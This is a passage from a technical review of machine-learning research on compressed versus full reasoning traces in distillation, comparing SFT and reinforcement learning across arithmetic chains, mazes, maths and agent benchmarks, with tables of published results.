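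Changes in response length are a clue to how the repair happened. Responses grew sharply when the reward first began to rise, then shrank as training settled, but with chains of 10, 12 and 14 operations their length stayed almost constant. Matsutani and colleagues think the models first went back to writing single operations throughout, then returned to pairs and kept a single operation for the remainder. That would be a real decision policy, and it would produce shorter responses than writing out every step.

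The sample outputs show that models can also reach the right answer by padding a leftover operation instead of writing it alone. On one chain with an odd number of operations, the Qwen model trained on composed traces works in pairs and then adds 2 on a separate line, though that line omits the item's name and label. The Llama model instead writes "10 * 1 + 2 = 12", inserting a multiplication by 1 so that the last line still contains two operations. The reward depends only on the answer, so both forms receive the same reward. The Llama model has learned to handle a leftover operation, but this sample doesn't show that it has learned to write a single step.

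Models trained on implicit traces needed fewer updates before their reward began to rise. Their format probably helped, because each line already contained just one written operation. These models only had to stop doing another operation silently before the written one, while the composed models had to produce a new kind of line or find a way to avoid needing it.

In another comparison, Matsutani and colleagues varied the SFT stage before RLVR. Models trained on explicit traces, or on an equal mixture of explicit and composed traces, improved on odd chains. A model trained only on final answers didn't improve at all. So the compressed traces had taught something that final answers alone had not, though not enough to solve the odd chains.

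These experiments all use one type of problem. The out-of-distribution problems have longer chains, sometimes with an odd number of operations, but never a new subject. The chains have no branches, so a model never has to choose between approaches or abandon one. The experiments on odd chains use only two models, each with 3 billion parameters. These experiments give good evidence about whether a student can split a merged step, but almost none about whether it checks its work.

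### Why an earlier study found better generalisation

Liu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2024, using three tasks. Models rearranged equations written in unfamiliar symbols, added numbers digit by digit, and followed a list of turns to find which way someone was facing at the end. The hardest tests used longer sums, equations with up to 14 variables instead of 7, and lists of 21 to 30 turns instead of at most 10.

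In each round, they mixed the full solutions with the correct shorter ones that a model had written on request. After five rounds, they trained a fresh model on the mixture, with no number of steps in the prompt. The table compares it with a model trained only on full solutions, on the hardest version of each task:

| Task | Llama 2 7B, full only | Llama 2 7B, mixture | phi-3-mini, full only | phi-3-mini, mixture |
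|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 7.9% | 8.1% | 4.1% | 11.1% |
| Addition | 0.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 15.0% |
| Turns | 42.0% | 51.8% | 62.7% | 73.9% |

Extra training doesn't seem to explain the gains. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama 2 a similar number of updates on full solutions alone, it scored between 2.4% and 4.5% on the hard equations, compared with 14.3% when trained on the mixture. But the results vary a lot between runs. For phi-3-mini on the hard turns, the standard deviation across three runs with full solutions was 18 points, more than the gain.

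The most important difference from the arithmetic chains is that this training set never loses the full solutions. A student sees each operation written out alone and also sees some merged, so it has an example to follow when it needs a single step. Liu and colleagues tested what happens without the full solutions, using phi-3-mini on the equations:

| Training data | Familiar problems | Somewhat longer | Much longer |
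|---|---|---|---|
| Full solutions only | 99.6% | 98.0% | 4.1% |
| Shortened solutions only | 98.7% | 93.7% | 7.9% |
| Both | 99.9% | 99.0% | 11.1% |

Removing the full solutions made the student worse at every length. But even when trained only on shortened solutions, it did not come close to the collapse that Matsutani and colleagues found on odd chains. A likely reason is that the model wrote the shortened solutions itself and skipped steps in different places, instead of always merging them in pairs. The test was also easier in that no problem required a step the student had only seen merged with another.

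The addition results show that a student can gain from shortening its reasoning without getting better at deciding when to shorten. Full solutions take about one line per digit, so adding two numbers of four to seven digits should take at least four lines. Llama 2 trained on full solutions wrote 3.7 lines on average and got every problem wrong. It had apparently learned to stop at about the length of its training examples, so full traces can also teach surface imitation. The model trained on the mixture wrote only 2.1 lines but added several digits in each, so it could fit more of a long sum into a short trace. That helped a little, but it still solved only 4.8% of the problems.

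The first round also shows that merging steps is no easier to learn than splitting them. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama 2 to solve equations in one step fewer than the full solution, it always used the requested number of steps but got only 8.1% right. With two fewer steps, it got 2.8% right. On the other two tasks, it didn't shorten its solutions until they supplied handmade examples of skipping. Repeated rounds of filtering eventually raised the accuracy of the shortened equation solutions above 90%. Much of this improvement came from checking the answers, as it did with RLVR on the odd chains.

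Liu and colleagues also suggest that the skill of skipping steps carries over between tasks. They trained phi-3-mini with shortened solutions for two of the tasks and only full solutions for the third. Accuracy on the third task's hard problems rose from 1.9% to 7.1% for equations and from 75.8% to 80.0% for turns, but fell from 4.2% to 2.4% for addition. The number of steps on the third task barely changed in any of these cases, so some accuracy carried over without a tendency to skip steps.

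None of these gains appeared on school word problems. Liu and colleagues trained on problems with solutions of up to four steps and tested on 225 longer ones. Accuracy was 61.3% with full solutions and 60.4% after five rounds, while the average number of steps fell from 6.5 to 5.8. With so few problems, the difference in accuracy is too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers found that the intermediate steps often contained errors, and that it was hard to train the model to use fewer steps because many questions needed every step.

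### Training on shortest paths

A single chain of arithmetic has no wrong turns, so these experiments can't show whether students learn to backtrack. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, study backtracking with a kind of maze. One junction leads to several corridors, and the target is at the end of one of them. Each corridor is a row of links, and each link consists of several parallel passages between the same two points. The model chooses each move based only on its current passage and direction. It has no information about where the target is or which corridors it has tried, so it often enters the wrong one.

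After pretraining, the model chooses at random among the available passages. Wei and Kim then fine-tune it on shortest paths from the start to a target. They prove that it learns to keep moving forwards with near certainty and that its behaviour on the way back doesn't change. No training path contains a backward move, so the SFT loss doesn't affect those choices.

Suppose the model has to get out of a dead end, and each link on the way has five parallel passages. At the end of a link farther from the junction, five of the six available passages lead towards the junction. At the nearer end only one of the six does, because the other five go back through the link. The chance of getting past one link is therefore 5/6 × 1/6, or about 14%. If the model turns round at any point, its training takes it all the way back to the dead end. About one attempt in 370 gets out when there are three links,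 and about one in 7 trillion when there are 15.

RLVR rewards the model for reaching the target and penalises every move, so the model learns to keep going in both directions. In a simulation with 15 corridors of 15 links each, the model needed about 900 moves on average to find the target. With *W* corridors, *K* links in each and *L* passages per link, Wei and Kim put the expected search time on the order of *WK* moves after RLVR and *WL*^*K* after SFT on shortest paths.

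They also prove that SFT works well with different traces. A pretrained model fine-tuned on the RLVR model's paths, including its visits to wrong corridors and its retreats from them, also has a search time on the order of *WK*. So SFT on shortest paths fails because of what those paths leave out, not because the training is supervised. An outside program can supply part of what is missing by preventing the model from using any passage twice in the same direction, which reduces the search time after SFT on shortest paths to the order of *WKL*.

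How much of this applies to language models depends mainly on what they can do before fine-tuning. The pretrained model in the maze backtracks at random, and SFT on shortest paths doesn't improve this. If the model had already backtracked well, the same training would have left that ability intact, because the model has separate parameters for forward and backward choices. Language models start with some ability to backtrack but don't have this separation, so the maze can't show how much of that ability they would keep. A language model can also read its earlier work and may avoid a wrong approach in the first place.

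Yu and colleagues claim more broadly in their survey that models trained on shortest paths fail to acquire backtracking, while models trained with RLVR do. They cite Wei and Kim together with *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Judging by its title, the second paper is about what RLVR does to base models, not what shortest paths leave out. Wei and Kim contribute a proof and a simulation that involve no language model, so the survey's wording is stronger than their evidence.

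*Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports related experiments with trained networks. Its models have no text input or output and solve problems by drawing a sequence of images of their working. On arithmetic and word problems, the efficient demonstrations perform one to three operations per image, much like compressed traces of mixed granularity. After training on these, a model with 130 million parameters reached 84.6% on word problems with reinforcement learning and at most 39.0% with more SFT. On arithmetic expressions, as with the odd chains, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers led the model to split steps that its demonstrations had merged, and the average number of images rose from 3.4 to 4.0.

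On four further tasks that mix text and pictures, Chu and colleagues started from demonstrations with detours, such as marking the wrong region and then correcting it. They then compared further SFT on direct solutions with SFT on the model's own shortest successful attempts, which they count as a form of reinforcement learning. Training on the model's own attempts did better on all four tasks at 130 million parameters. On a task that combines arithmetic, counting dots and painting a region, for example, it scored 73.2%, compared with 61.0% for direct solutions. But it could make up to four updates in each round of training, while SFT on direct solutions made one. A problem also counts as solved only if the model uses the fewest possible images, so a model that makes a mistake and repairs it gets no credit.

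## Distillation experiments that replace long traces with compressed ones

In the arithmetic chains, compression removed only routine sums. Traces from a real reasoning model also contain false starts, repeated checks and changes of approach, and nobody knows in advance which of these a student model needs in its training data. One way to find out is to train two copies of the same student, one on full traces and one on shortened versions, and give both the same tests. Griot and colleagues ran a large comparison of this kind, and the students trained on full traces did better every time.

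### Full traces against rewritten ones

The two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, answered questions mostly from mathematics and medicine, and the students trained only on traces that reached the correct answer. The gpt-oss traces are about half as long as the Qwen traces. Llama-3.3-70B compressed the Qwen traces to 14.2% of their length and the gpt-oss traces to 21.0%. Ministral-3-14B compressed them further, to 8.6% and 14.7% respectively.

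The four students had between 0.8 and 20 billion parameters. Three were fine-tuned both in full and with LoRA, which needs fewer resources because it freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. There were 48 runs in total, including some that trained students on answers alone.

The table gives the share of all test questions that the students got right after full fine-tuning:

| Student | Teacher | Full traces | Llama rewrites | Ministral rewrites |
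|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen | 53.2% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | gpt-oss | 57.7% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen | 71.5% | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss | 75.4% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen | 86.6% | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss | 86.6% | 83.0% | 81.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen | 81.5% | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss | 84.4% | 77.6% | 76.7% |

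Students trained on rewritten traces scored 3.2 to 8.5 points lower than those trained on full traces, and full traces also gave better results in every LoRA comparison. But with rewritten traces, the 9-billion-parameter student of the Qwen teacher wrote a median of 1,004 or 685 characters of reasoning instead of 4,180, and it trained three to four times as fast. That may be a good trade for a developer who cares mainly about cost.

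But shorter traces aren't always worse. Full traces from gpt-oss-120B contain about half as many tokens as those from the Qwen teacher, yet students trained on them did as well or better in every case. The teachers also differ in other ways, and halving a trace is much milder than cutting it by 85%. Still, learning from a teacher that reasons briefly doesn't seem to hurt the student, whereas heavily rewriting long traces does.

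The 8,192-token cap favoured students that write less, which probably explains why rewriting appeared to help only in mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on mathematics when trained on rewritten Qwen traces than on full ones, but the full-trace students hit the cap on 6% of all questions after full fine-tuning and 15% after LoRA. With the shorter gpt-oss traces, those rates fell to 2% and 4%, and students trained on full traces scored 6 to 14 points higher on mathematics than those trained on rewritten ones. A higher cap would probably have widened the overall gap in favour of full traces.

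Every student made one pass through its data, so the students with rewritten traces trained on only 12–30% as many tokens. Matsutani and colleagues found that coarser traces need more data, so some of the gap might close with more examples, but Griot and colleagues didn't test this. They also ran each configuration only once and didn't compare the results with untrained students, so they can't show whether students learned a skill from the compressed traces or merely kept one they already had.

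### Questions outside the training subjects

Griot and colleagues tested the students on two groups of out-of-distribution questions, which differ from the training data in subject and partly in format. The "OOD reasoning" group contains mostly everyday questions, such as which sentence best continues a story or what a pronoun refers to. The "OOD knowledge" group covers humanities, social sciences and other subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

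If compressed traces teach only surface imitation, rewriting should lower scores more on these questions than on familiar ones. The next table gives the average points lost by switching from full to rewritten traces, across both teachers, both rewriting models and both training methods. The familiar column weights mathematics, science, medicine and common sense equally.

| Students | Familiar subjects | OOD reasoning | OOD knowledge |
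|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B | 4.3 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B and Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

The two weaker students' losses did not clearly differ between familiar and unfamiliar questions. In all 12 comparisons, though, the two stronger students lost more points on OOD reasoning than they did on average on familiar questions. The gap is wider when OOD reasoning is compared only with the most similar familiar subjects, common sense and science, where these students lost only 3.1 and 2.3 points. The 12 comparisons are far from independent because they share test questions and full-trace students, but the pattern is too regular to dismiss.

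This is modest evidence for surface imitation. The stronger students relied more on resemblance to their training questions when they had learned from rewritten traces, but they showed no extra loss on the new exam subjects. Neither group includes longer or harder problems, where a fixed habit of brevity should do the most damage. Working out what a pronoun refers to needs no more reasoning than the medical questions in the training set. Multiple choice can also hide weak reasoning, since about 88% of the familiar test questions ask for a letter, which a student can reach by elimination or luck.

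The students closely copied the length of their training traces. The Llama rewrites of the Qwen traces averaged 1,008 characters, and the students trained on them had median output lengths of 1,004 to 1,085 characters, regardless of model size. But these medians cover all test questions, so they don't show whether students wrote more on harder questions.

### Did the rewriting remove anything the students needed?

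Shorter training traces might do worse because they contain fewer tokens. To check this, Griot and colleagues truncated each full Qwen trace to the length of its Ministral rewrite, kept the final answer, and trained seven more students. They conclude that rewriting usually works better than truncating. At exactly equal length, however, the Ministral rewrites won four comparisons and lost three, and all the losses came from the two stronger students.

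The overall scores combine subjects with very different results. On mathematics, the 9-billion-parameter student trained with LoRA scored 94.3% with full traces, 88.9% with Ministral rewrites, 61.2% with cut traces and 31.9% with answers alone. On medicine, the cut traces did slightly better than the rewrites, at 71.8% against 69.5%. This is probably because the opening of a medical trace already contains the relevant facts, whereas a calculation that breaks off halfway teaches the student to answer before working out the result. The rewrites therefore kept most of what the student needs for mathematics, but this barely affects the score on a test made up mainly of medical questions.

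Students trained on cut traces also usually wrote more than students trained on rewrites of the same length. For the 9-billion-parameter student trained with LoRA, the median output was 1,668 characters after training on cut traces and 700 after training on rewrites. Students therefore don't simply copy the length of their training traces. How much they write may depend on whether those traces come to a natural end.

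Training on answers alone gave the worst results in nearly every case. Under full fine-tuning, two of the three students trained this way kept generating text until they hit the length cap on 99.9% of questions. A failure to stop is little evidence of the value of reasoning, so this group is a poor substitute for a matched comparison of training with and without the thinking section.

Griot and colleagues also checked whether the rewriting models had introduced mistakes by having a third model compare each rewritten Qwen trace with its original. It judged about 98% of the rewrites faithful. They infer from this that most of the lost accuracy comes from removing redundant deliberation that the student would otherwise have imitated. But if deliberation raises a student's accuracy, it isn't redundant for the student, even if a reader can follow the argument without it. The third model also had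 instructions to accept the removal of false starts and repeated exploration, so it could not flag missing exploration.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared two instructions for the model that rewrites the traces. (This is a different Yu group from the one that surveyed supervised fine-tuning.) They started with 1,000 questions and long traces from DeepSeek R1. One instruction asked for traces as short as possible, with only the key information. The other asked the model to keep the original structure, including verification and attempts at different approaches. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, on several combinations of these traces. They tested it on MATH500 (500 problems from the MATH collection), AIME24 (30 harder competition problems) and GPQA Diamond.

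| Training traces | MATH500 | AIME24 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full only | 92.4% | 53.3% | 59.1% |
| Short only, structure kept | 82.6% | 16.7% | 49.0% |
| Full and short, structure kept | 94.6% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Full and short, shortened freely | 85.4% | 33.3% | 53.5% |

Replacing one kind of short trace with the other lowered the student's AIME24 score by eight problems out of 30, even though the student still had every full trace. This suggests that a student learns partly from checks and alternative attempts. The free rewrites were probably also shorter, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of structure and length.

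The student trained only on short traces lost 37 points on the hardest problems and 10 on MATH500. It also adjusted its length less, writing about twice as much on AIME24 as on MATH500, while the full-trace student wrote more than four times as much. Both results fit the prediction for surface imitation better than any result in the larger experiment by Griot and colleagues, although both come from one model and a tiny training set.

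### Mixing long and short traces

The mixture scored best in that table, and it also shortened responses by 48% on average compared with full traces alone. During training, each prompt asked for either detailed or brief thinking, depending on the trace that followed. At test time, the prompt asked for something in between. Yu, Yuan and colleagues halved the number of passes to keep the number of training examples equal, so the gain doesn't come from extra training.

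However, the mixture didn't improve short reasoning. When prompted to think briefly, the same student scored 81.0% on MATH500 and 20.0% on AIME24, about the same as the student trained only on short traces. The in-between setting worked because the student still wrote long traces when it needed them, averaging about 40,000 characters on AIME24 compared with 8,600 on MATH500. The student could still reason at length and adjust how much it wrote, which is useful but different from learning which steps it can skip on a hard problem. The in-between setting's lead over full traces on AIME24 is also only two problems.

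Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, list a lower average across the same three tests for the mixture (71.90) than for ordinary SFT on full traces (73.51). The 71.90 may not come from a new run, because it exactly matches the average of the scores that Yu, Yuan and colleagues published. Yu, Yuan and colleagues' own full-trace student averaged only 68.3, with the same model and the same 1,000 questions. The two full-trace baselines differ by more than the effect either group reports, so it remains unclear whether the mixture beats full traces. This difference is too small to explain the collapse of the student trained only on short traces.

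### Dropping the middle

Hwang and colleagues shorten traces without rewriting them. They split each trace at blank lines and keep the steps at the beginning and the end, which removes about 20% of the tokens across the dataset. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the same 1,000 questions, they obtained these averages:

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full | 73.5 |
| Beginning and end | 75.2 |
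| Beginning only | 73.7 |
| End only | 71.8 |
| Randomly chosen steps | 70.9 |
| Rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.1 |

The small gain over full traces also appeared with Qwen3-8B-Base, and with 8- and 4-billion-parameter models trained on 100,000 examples from another dataset. Most of the 32-billion-parameter model's improvement comes from AIME24, which has few problems, so the safest conclusion is that dropping the middle of a trace does no harm. The 13-point loss from Claude's rewrites is much harder to attribute to chance, and is further evidence that how a compressor changes a trace matters as well as how much it removes.

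To show that the middle of a trace is redundant, Hwang and colleagues replaced parts of each trace with text the model had written itself. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the original answer a higher probability. Perplexity was 1.54 with the full trace, 1.52 with a new middle, and 1.56 or 1.58 with a new beginning or end. These differences are tiny, and the test measures only what the model needs to state an answer once the search is over. The end of a trace often restates the result, so the middle adds little by then, but a student model still has to find the result first.

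They also point out that perplexity during training was lower without the middle sections, and take this as a sign of better learning. The experiment by Griot and colleagues is a reason for caution. Their cut traces produced a lower training loss than the Ministral rewrites in every configuration, and sometimes a lower loss than the full traces, yet students trained on the cut traces usually did worse.

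The trained students provide better evidence for redundancy. On four language benchmarks outside the main training subjects, including MMLU and a test of common misconceptions, the 4-billion-parameter student trained on compressed traces scored within 0.7 points of its counterpart trained on full traces. So compression did not visibly lower scores when the subject changed, but it was mild, keeping about 80% of the tokens. The students also didn't become uniformly concise. They shortened responses that would have exceeded 15,000 tokens and lengthened some of the others.

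Some of the apparent gain from shorter traces could come from not training on the middle of each trace, where the reasoning wanders most, rather than from brevity. In a reinforcement learning experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, Hwang and colleagues left the middle 20% of each trace in place but excluded those tokens from the update. The average score still rose from 51.2 to 52.4.

### Students that could already reason

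Most of the student models described so far had to learn long reasoning from the training traces. In *DRP*, Jiang, Li and Ferraro (2025) started with models that already reasoned at length and tried to make them briefer. The student writes a trace, and GPT-4o divides it into steps that each use one skill, such as reading off a quantity or applying a formula. GPT-4o then keeps, deletes, shortens or merges each step and rewrites the result in the student's own style. The training questions came from GSM8K (school word problems) and PRM12K.

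Jiang and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones on a 7-billion-parameter student. In one, GPT-4o pruned the student's traces without first dividing them into steps. In the other, the student trained on short solutions that GPT-4o had written from scratch. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

| Training traces | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
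| No further training | 91.7% (917) | 92.4% (2,486) | 15/30 (8,674) | 31/40 (4,845) |
| GPT-4o's own solutions | 90.7% (425) | 88.6% (2,152) | 13/30 (6,417) | 28/40 (4,279) |
| Pruned without dividing | 91.0% (434) | 88.6% (2,102) | 13/30 (6,201) | 29/40 (4,028) |
| Pruned skill by skill | 94.1% (328) | 93.0% (1,781) | 15/30 (4,966) | 33/40 (3,258) |

Jiang and colleagues label the last three tests out-of-distribution. That label is generous for MATH500, because its problems and PRM12K's both come from the MATH collection. AIME24 and AMC are better examples because their competition problems are harder, but together they have only 70 problems.

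The trace lengths are more revealing than the accuracies. The pruned training traces averaged 330 tokens and were cut off at 4,096, yet the student averaged 4,966 tokens on AIME24. It wrote longer traces when problems needed more work, even past the longest it had seen in fine-tuning, as the decision-policy hypothesis predicts. But the student averaged 8,674 tokens on these problems before fine-tuning, so it probably kept much of its old policy and shortened its traces. Another group trained on its own unpruned traces would have helped separate the effect of pruning from the effect of the extra training.

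Jiang and colleagues think that GPT-4o's own solutions did worse because they omit critical steps. These solutions were shorter, at 186 tokens, but they also came from a different model with a different approach, so the comparison changes several things at once. Comparing pruning with and without dividing the trace is a cleaner test, because GPT-4o works from the student's own traces in both cases. Pruning without dividing did no better than GPT-4o's solutions on MATH500 and AIME24. As with the two rewriting instructions, a compressor that treated the trace as a series of steps preserved more of the student's ability.

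A student's existing ability doesn't guarantee this result. Griot and colleagues' 20-billion-parameter student was also a reasoning model, but it scored up to 12 points lower on out-of-distribution reasoning when trained on rewritten traces than when trained on full ones. Jiang and colleagues compare against the student before fine-tuning instead, so both results could hold for the same model.

### Leaving the reasoning out

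In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) train a student on a teacher's actions, leaving the reasoning block empty. The student is an agent, a model that completes a task through a long series of actions. A second loss penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour on its own earlier outputs. At test time, they turn the student's reasoning back on.

Training on actions alone, with Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher, raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 7% to 18% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. When Kopiczko and colleagues added short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty block, Qwen3-4B reached 35%. Training on actions alone also raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 12% to 25%.

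This can be reconciled with the poor results that Griot and colleagues got from answers alone. Each action in a trajectory shows an intermediate step, so even the data for students trained on actions alone contained much of the working. The answer-only data that Griot and colleagues used contained none, and most of the students trained on it had no established reasoning habit to return to.

The students trained on full reasoning picked up the teacher's style, opening 85% of their reasoning blocks with its usual "The user wants". The other students kept their own "Okay", but their reasoning blocks got shorter. The median block fell from 541 tokens to 219 after training on actions alone, and to 49 with summaries, which is shorter than the teacher's. These students had no short reasoning blocks to copy, only empty ones, which they didn't copy. Some of the reasoning may have moved into the summaries,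 which the students had learned to write after the block.

The short reasoning blocks still seem to help. When Kopiczko and colleagues turned reasoning off for the larger student trained with summaries, its SWE-bench score fell from 21.7% to 5.1%. The student thus did best when it combined what it had learned from the teacher's actions with reasoning that the training data never showed.

The method also works with teachers whose reasoning is hidden. With visible outputs and reasoning summaries from GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-4B rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Nobody outside OpenAI can train a student on Luna's full reasoning, so these results don't show whether Qwen3-4B would have learned more from the full traces.

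## How training length, data and model size change the result

Most distillation experiments test a student once, at the end of a training run of preset length. A longer run, a more varied dataset or a stronger student can change the result, and sometimes reverse it. Much of the evidence for this comes from a wider debate about whether SFT can generalise at all, which mostly concerns uncompressed traces.

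### The claim that SFT memorises

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) made the claim that most later work tests. (This is a different Chu group from the one whose models draw their working.) The paper uses two tasks. In the first, the model combines the numbers on four playing cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model follows directions through a city, moving by compass directions in training and by turns such as "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always states the current rule, so the model has the information it needs.

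The starting point was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after a first round of SFT. Chu, Zhai and colleagues then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. The table gives the success rate under the changed rule, or the share of correct moves for navigation:

| Task | Starting point | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
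| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The pattern was similar when the test differed from training only in its pictures. When models were trained on black cards, more SFT lowered their accuracy on red cards from 23.6% to 13.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 41.2%.

The collapse in navigation was large, but reinforcement learning still failed on 85% of hands in the card game. Its gains also depended on how many times a program could check the model's answer and let it try again. Under the changed card rule, reinforcement learning gained 6.0 points with up to ten checks, but only 0.5 with a single check. It also failed without the first round of SFT, because the model's answers were too disorganised to score. It couldn't repair a model that SFT had overtrained either, which fits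 Kong and colleagues' theorem that reinforcement learning can't amplify a behaviour that has disappeared.

Ren and colleagues point out that the SFT data in this experiment contained no long reasoning. The experiment is therefore closest to the most extreme compression, where only the answer is left, and is poor evidence about traces that keep most of their steps.

### Prompts that never change

Much of the collapse has a simple explanation. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After training on correct moves alone, Qwen solved 98% of familiar Sokoban puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the four moves, for example to A, B, C and D.

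Lin and colleagues then used a prompt with new names but a scoring program that accepted only the old ones. Qwen succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied in training. Llama ignored that part on both tasks, but Qwen did not ignore it on the card game.

Giving the moves random names in each training example largely fixed the problem. Success with unfamiliar names rose from zero to at least 84%. But varied prompts did little for harder problems, as Qwen's results on the card game show:

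| Training | Familiar rule | Face cards count as 5 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 61% | 23% | 2% | 0% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 78% | 71% | 3% | 1% |
| Reasoning traces | 95% | 90% | 80% | 26% |
| Reasoning traces, varied prompts | 96% | 93% | 84% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93% | 80% | 69% | 22% |

The comparison with reinforcement learning favours SFT. The reasoning traces came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the SFT student models picked up some of what it had learned. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its test scores, and their Sokoban reward accepted only the solver's own move, even when another was just as good. These problems are less likely to explain the difference between training on answers and training on traces. Student models that had seen no reasoning could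 follow a changed rule but failed almost completely on larger numbers.

The students that couldn't handle a leftover operation in the arithmetic chains may have had the same problem as Qwen in Sokoban, because the grouping in their traces never varied. If so, Lin and colleagues' remedy might carry over as varying the amount of compression and stating it in the prompt, as TokenSkip does, but they didn't test it on compressed traces.

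### Scores that fall and then recover

Ren and colleagues trained on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one correct response from Qwen3-32B of up to 16,384 tokens. Their main student was Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with no earlier instruction tuning, and it went through the data eight times. Besides mathematics, they tested programming with LiveCodeBench, science with GPQA Diamond, and instruction following with IFEval, which checks whether a response meets explicit requirements. These tests differ from the training data in subject and format. The table gives averages over three runs:

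| Passes through the data | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 1 | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 2 | 55.3% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 8 | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

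Every score in the table outside mathematics fell sharply at first but ended above its starting point. After one pass, mathematics had improved a lot, programming and science had improved slightly, and instruction following had worsened. Ren and colleagues found similar results in a separate one-pass run with its own learning-rate schedule. They argue that some earlier reports of SFT failing to generalise came from stopping training too soon.

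Response length moved in the opposite direction to accuracy. After a quarter of a pass through the training data, the student averaged 27,300 tokens per response on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This was far longer than any training example and close to the 32,768-token cap, so many answers probably never finished. Part of the early fall in accuracy was therefore a failure to stop rather than a failure to reason.

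The student seems to have learned the style of long reasoning before it could use it. Ren and colleagues counted phrases that suggest backtracking, such as "wait" and "let me recheck". Wrong answers on GPQA Diamond contained 26.8 of these per 1,000 tokens after one pass over the training data and 9.9 after eight. They also compared two attempts at the same geometry problem. Halfway through the first pass, the model derived an equation it couldn't solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and continued until it ran out of tokens. After eight passes, it made an arithmetic mistake, found it by solving the problem a second way, and fixed it. The later attempt is what a decision policy should produce, but it is a single example, and the phrase counts don't show whether the checks were useful.

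Scores don't always recover fully. With Granite-4.1-8B-Base, scores in mathematics, programming and science recovered, but IFEval fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and then rose only to 42.3%. Training for too long can also lower scores. With a high constant learning rate, the 14-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 51.3% after four passes to 30.9% after sixteen. Sixteen passes did no harm when the learning rate decayed.

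Repetition helped when the number of updates was held constant. Eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 61.7% on AIME24, compared with 48.0% for one pass through 20,000. This may not hold for compressed traces, since repetition made students worse in the arithmetic chains when the traces left out operations.

### Full traces against final summaries

Ren and colleagues also ran a matched test of one kind of compression. Each of the teacher's responses has a long thinking section followed by a step-by-step solution. They trained a second copy of the student on the same problems with the thinking section removed, so that it saw only these final summaries. It learned to write much less, averaging 815 tokens on MATH500 instead of 5,300. The table compares single runs of the 14-billion-parameter student:

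| Test | Training traces | Half a pass | One pass | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Full | 38.0% | 50.7% | 66.0% |
| AIME24 | Summaries | 15.0% | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Full | 39.2% | 49.0% | 63.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Summaries | 44.4% | 45.5% | 48.3% |
| IFEval | Full | 46.2% | 59.6% | 68.9% |
| IFEval | Summaries | 66.8% | 65.8% | 71.7% |

On the science questions, students trained on summaries scored higher than those trained on full traces after half a pass through the data, but 15 points lower after eight passes. Long traces take longer to learn, so a short training run favours compressed ones. *Compress-Distill* trained every student for a single pass, so it may have understated the advantage of full traces. Summaries kept a small lead on IFEval, which tests following instructions more than searching for an answer.

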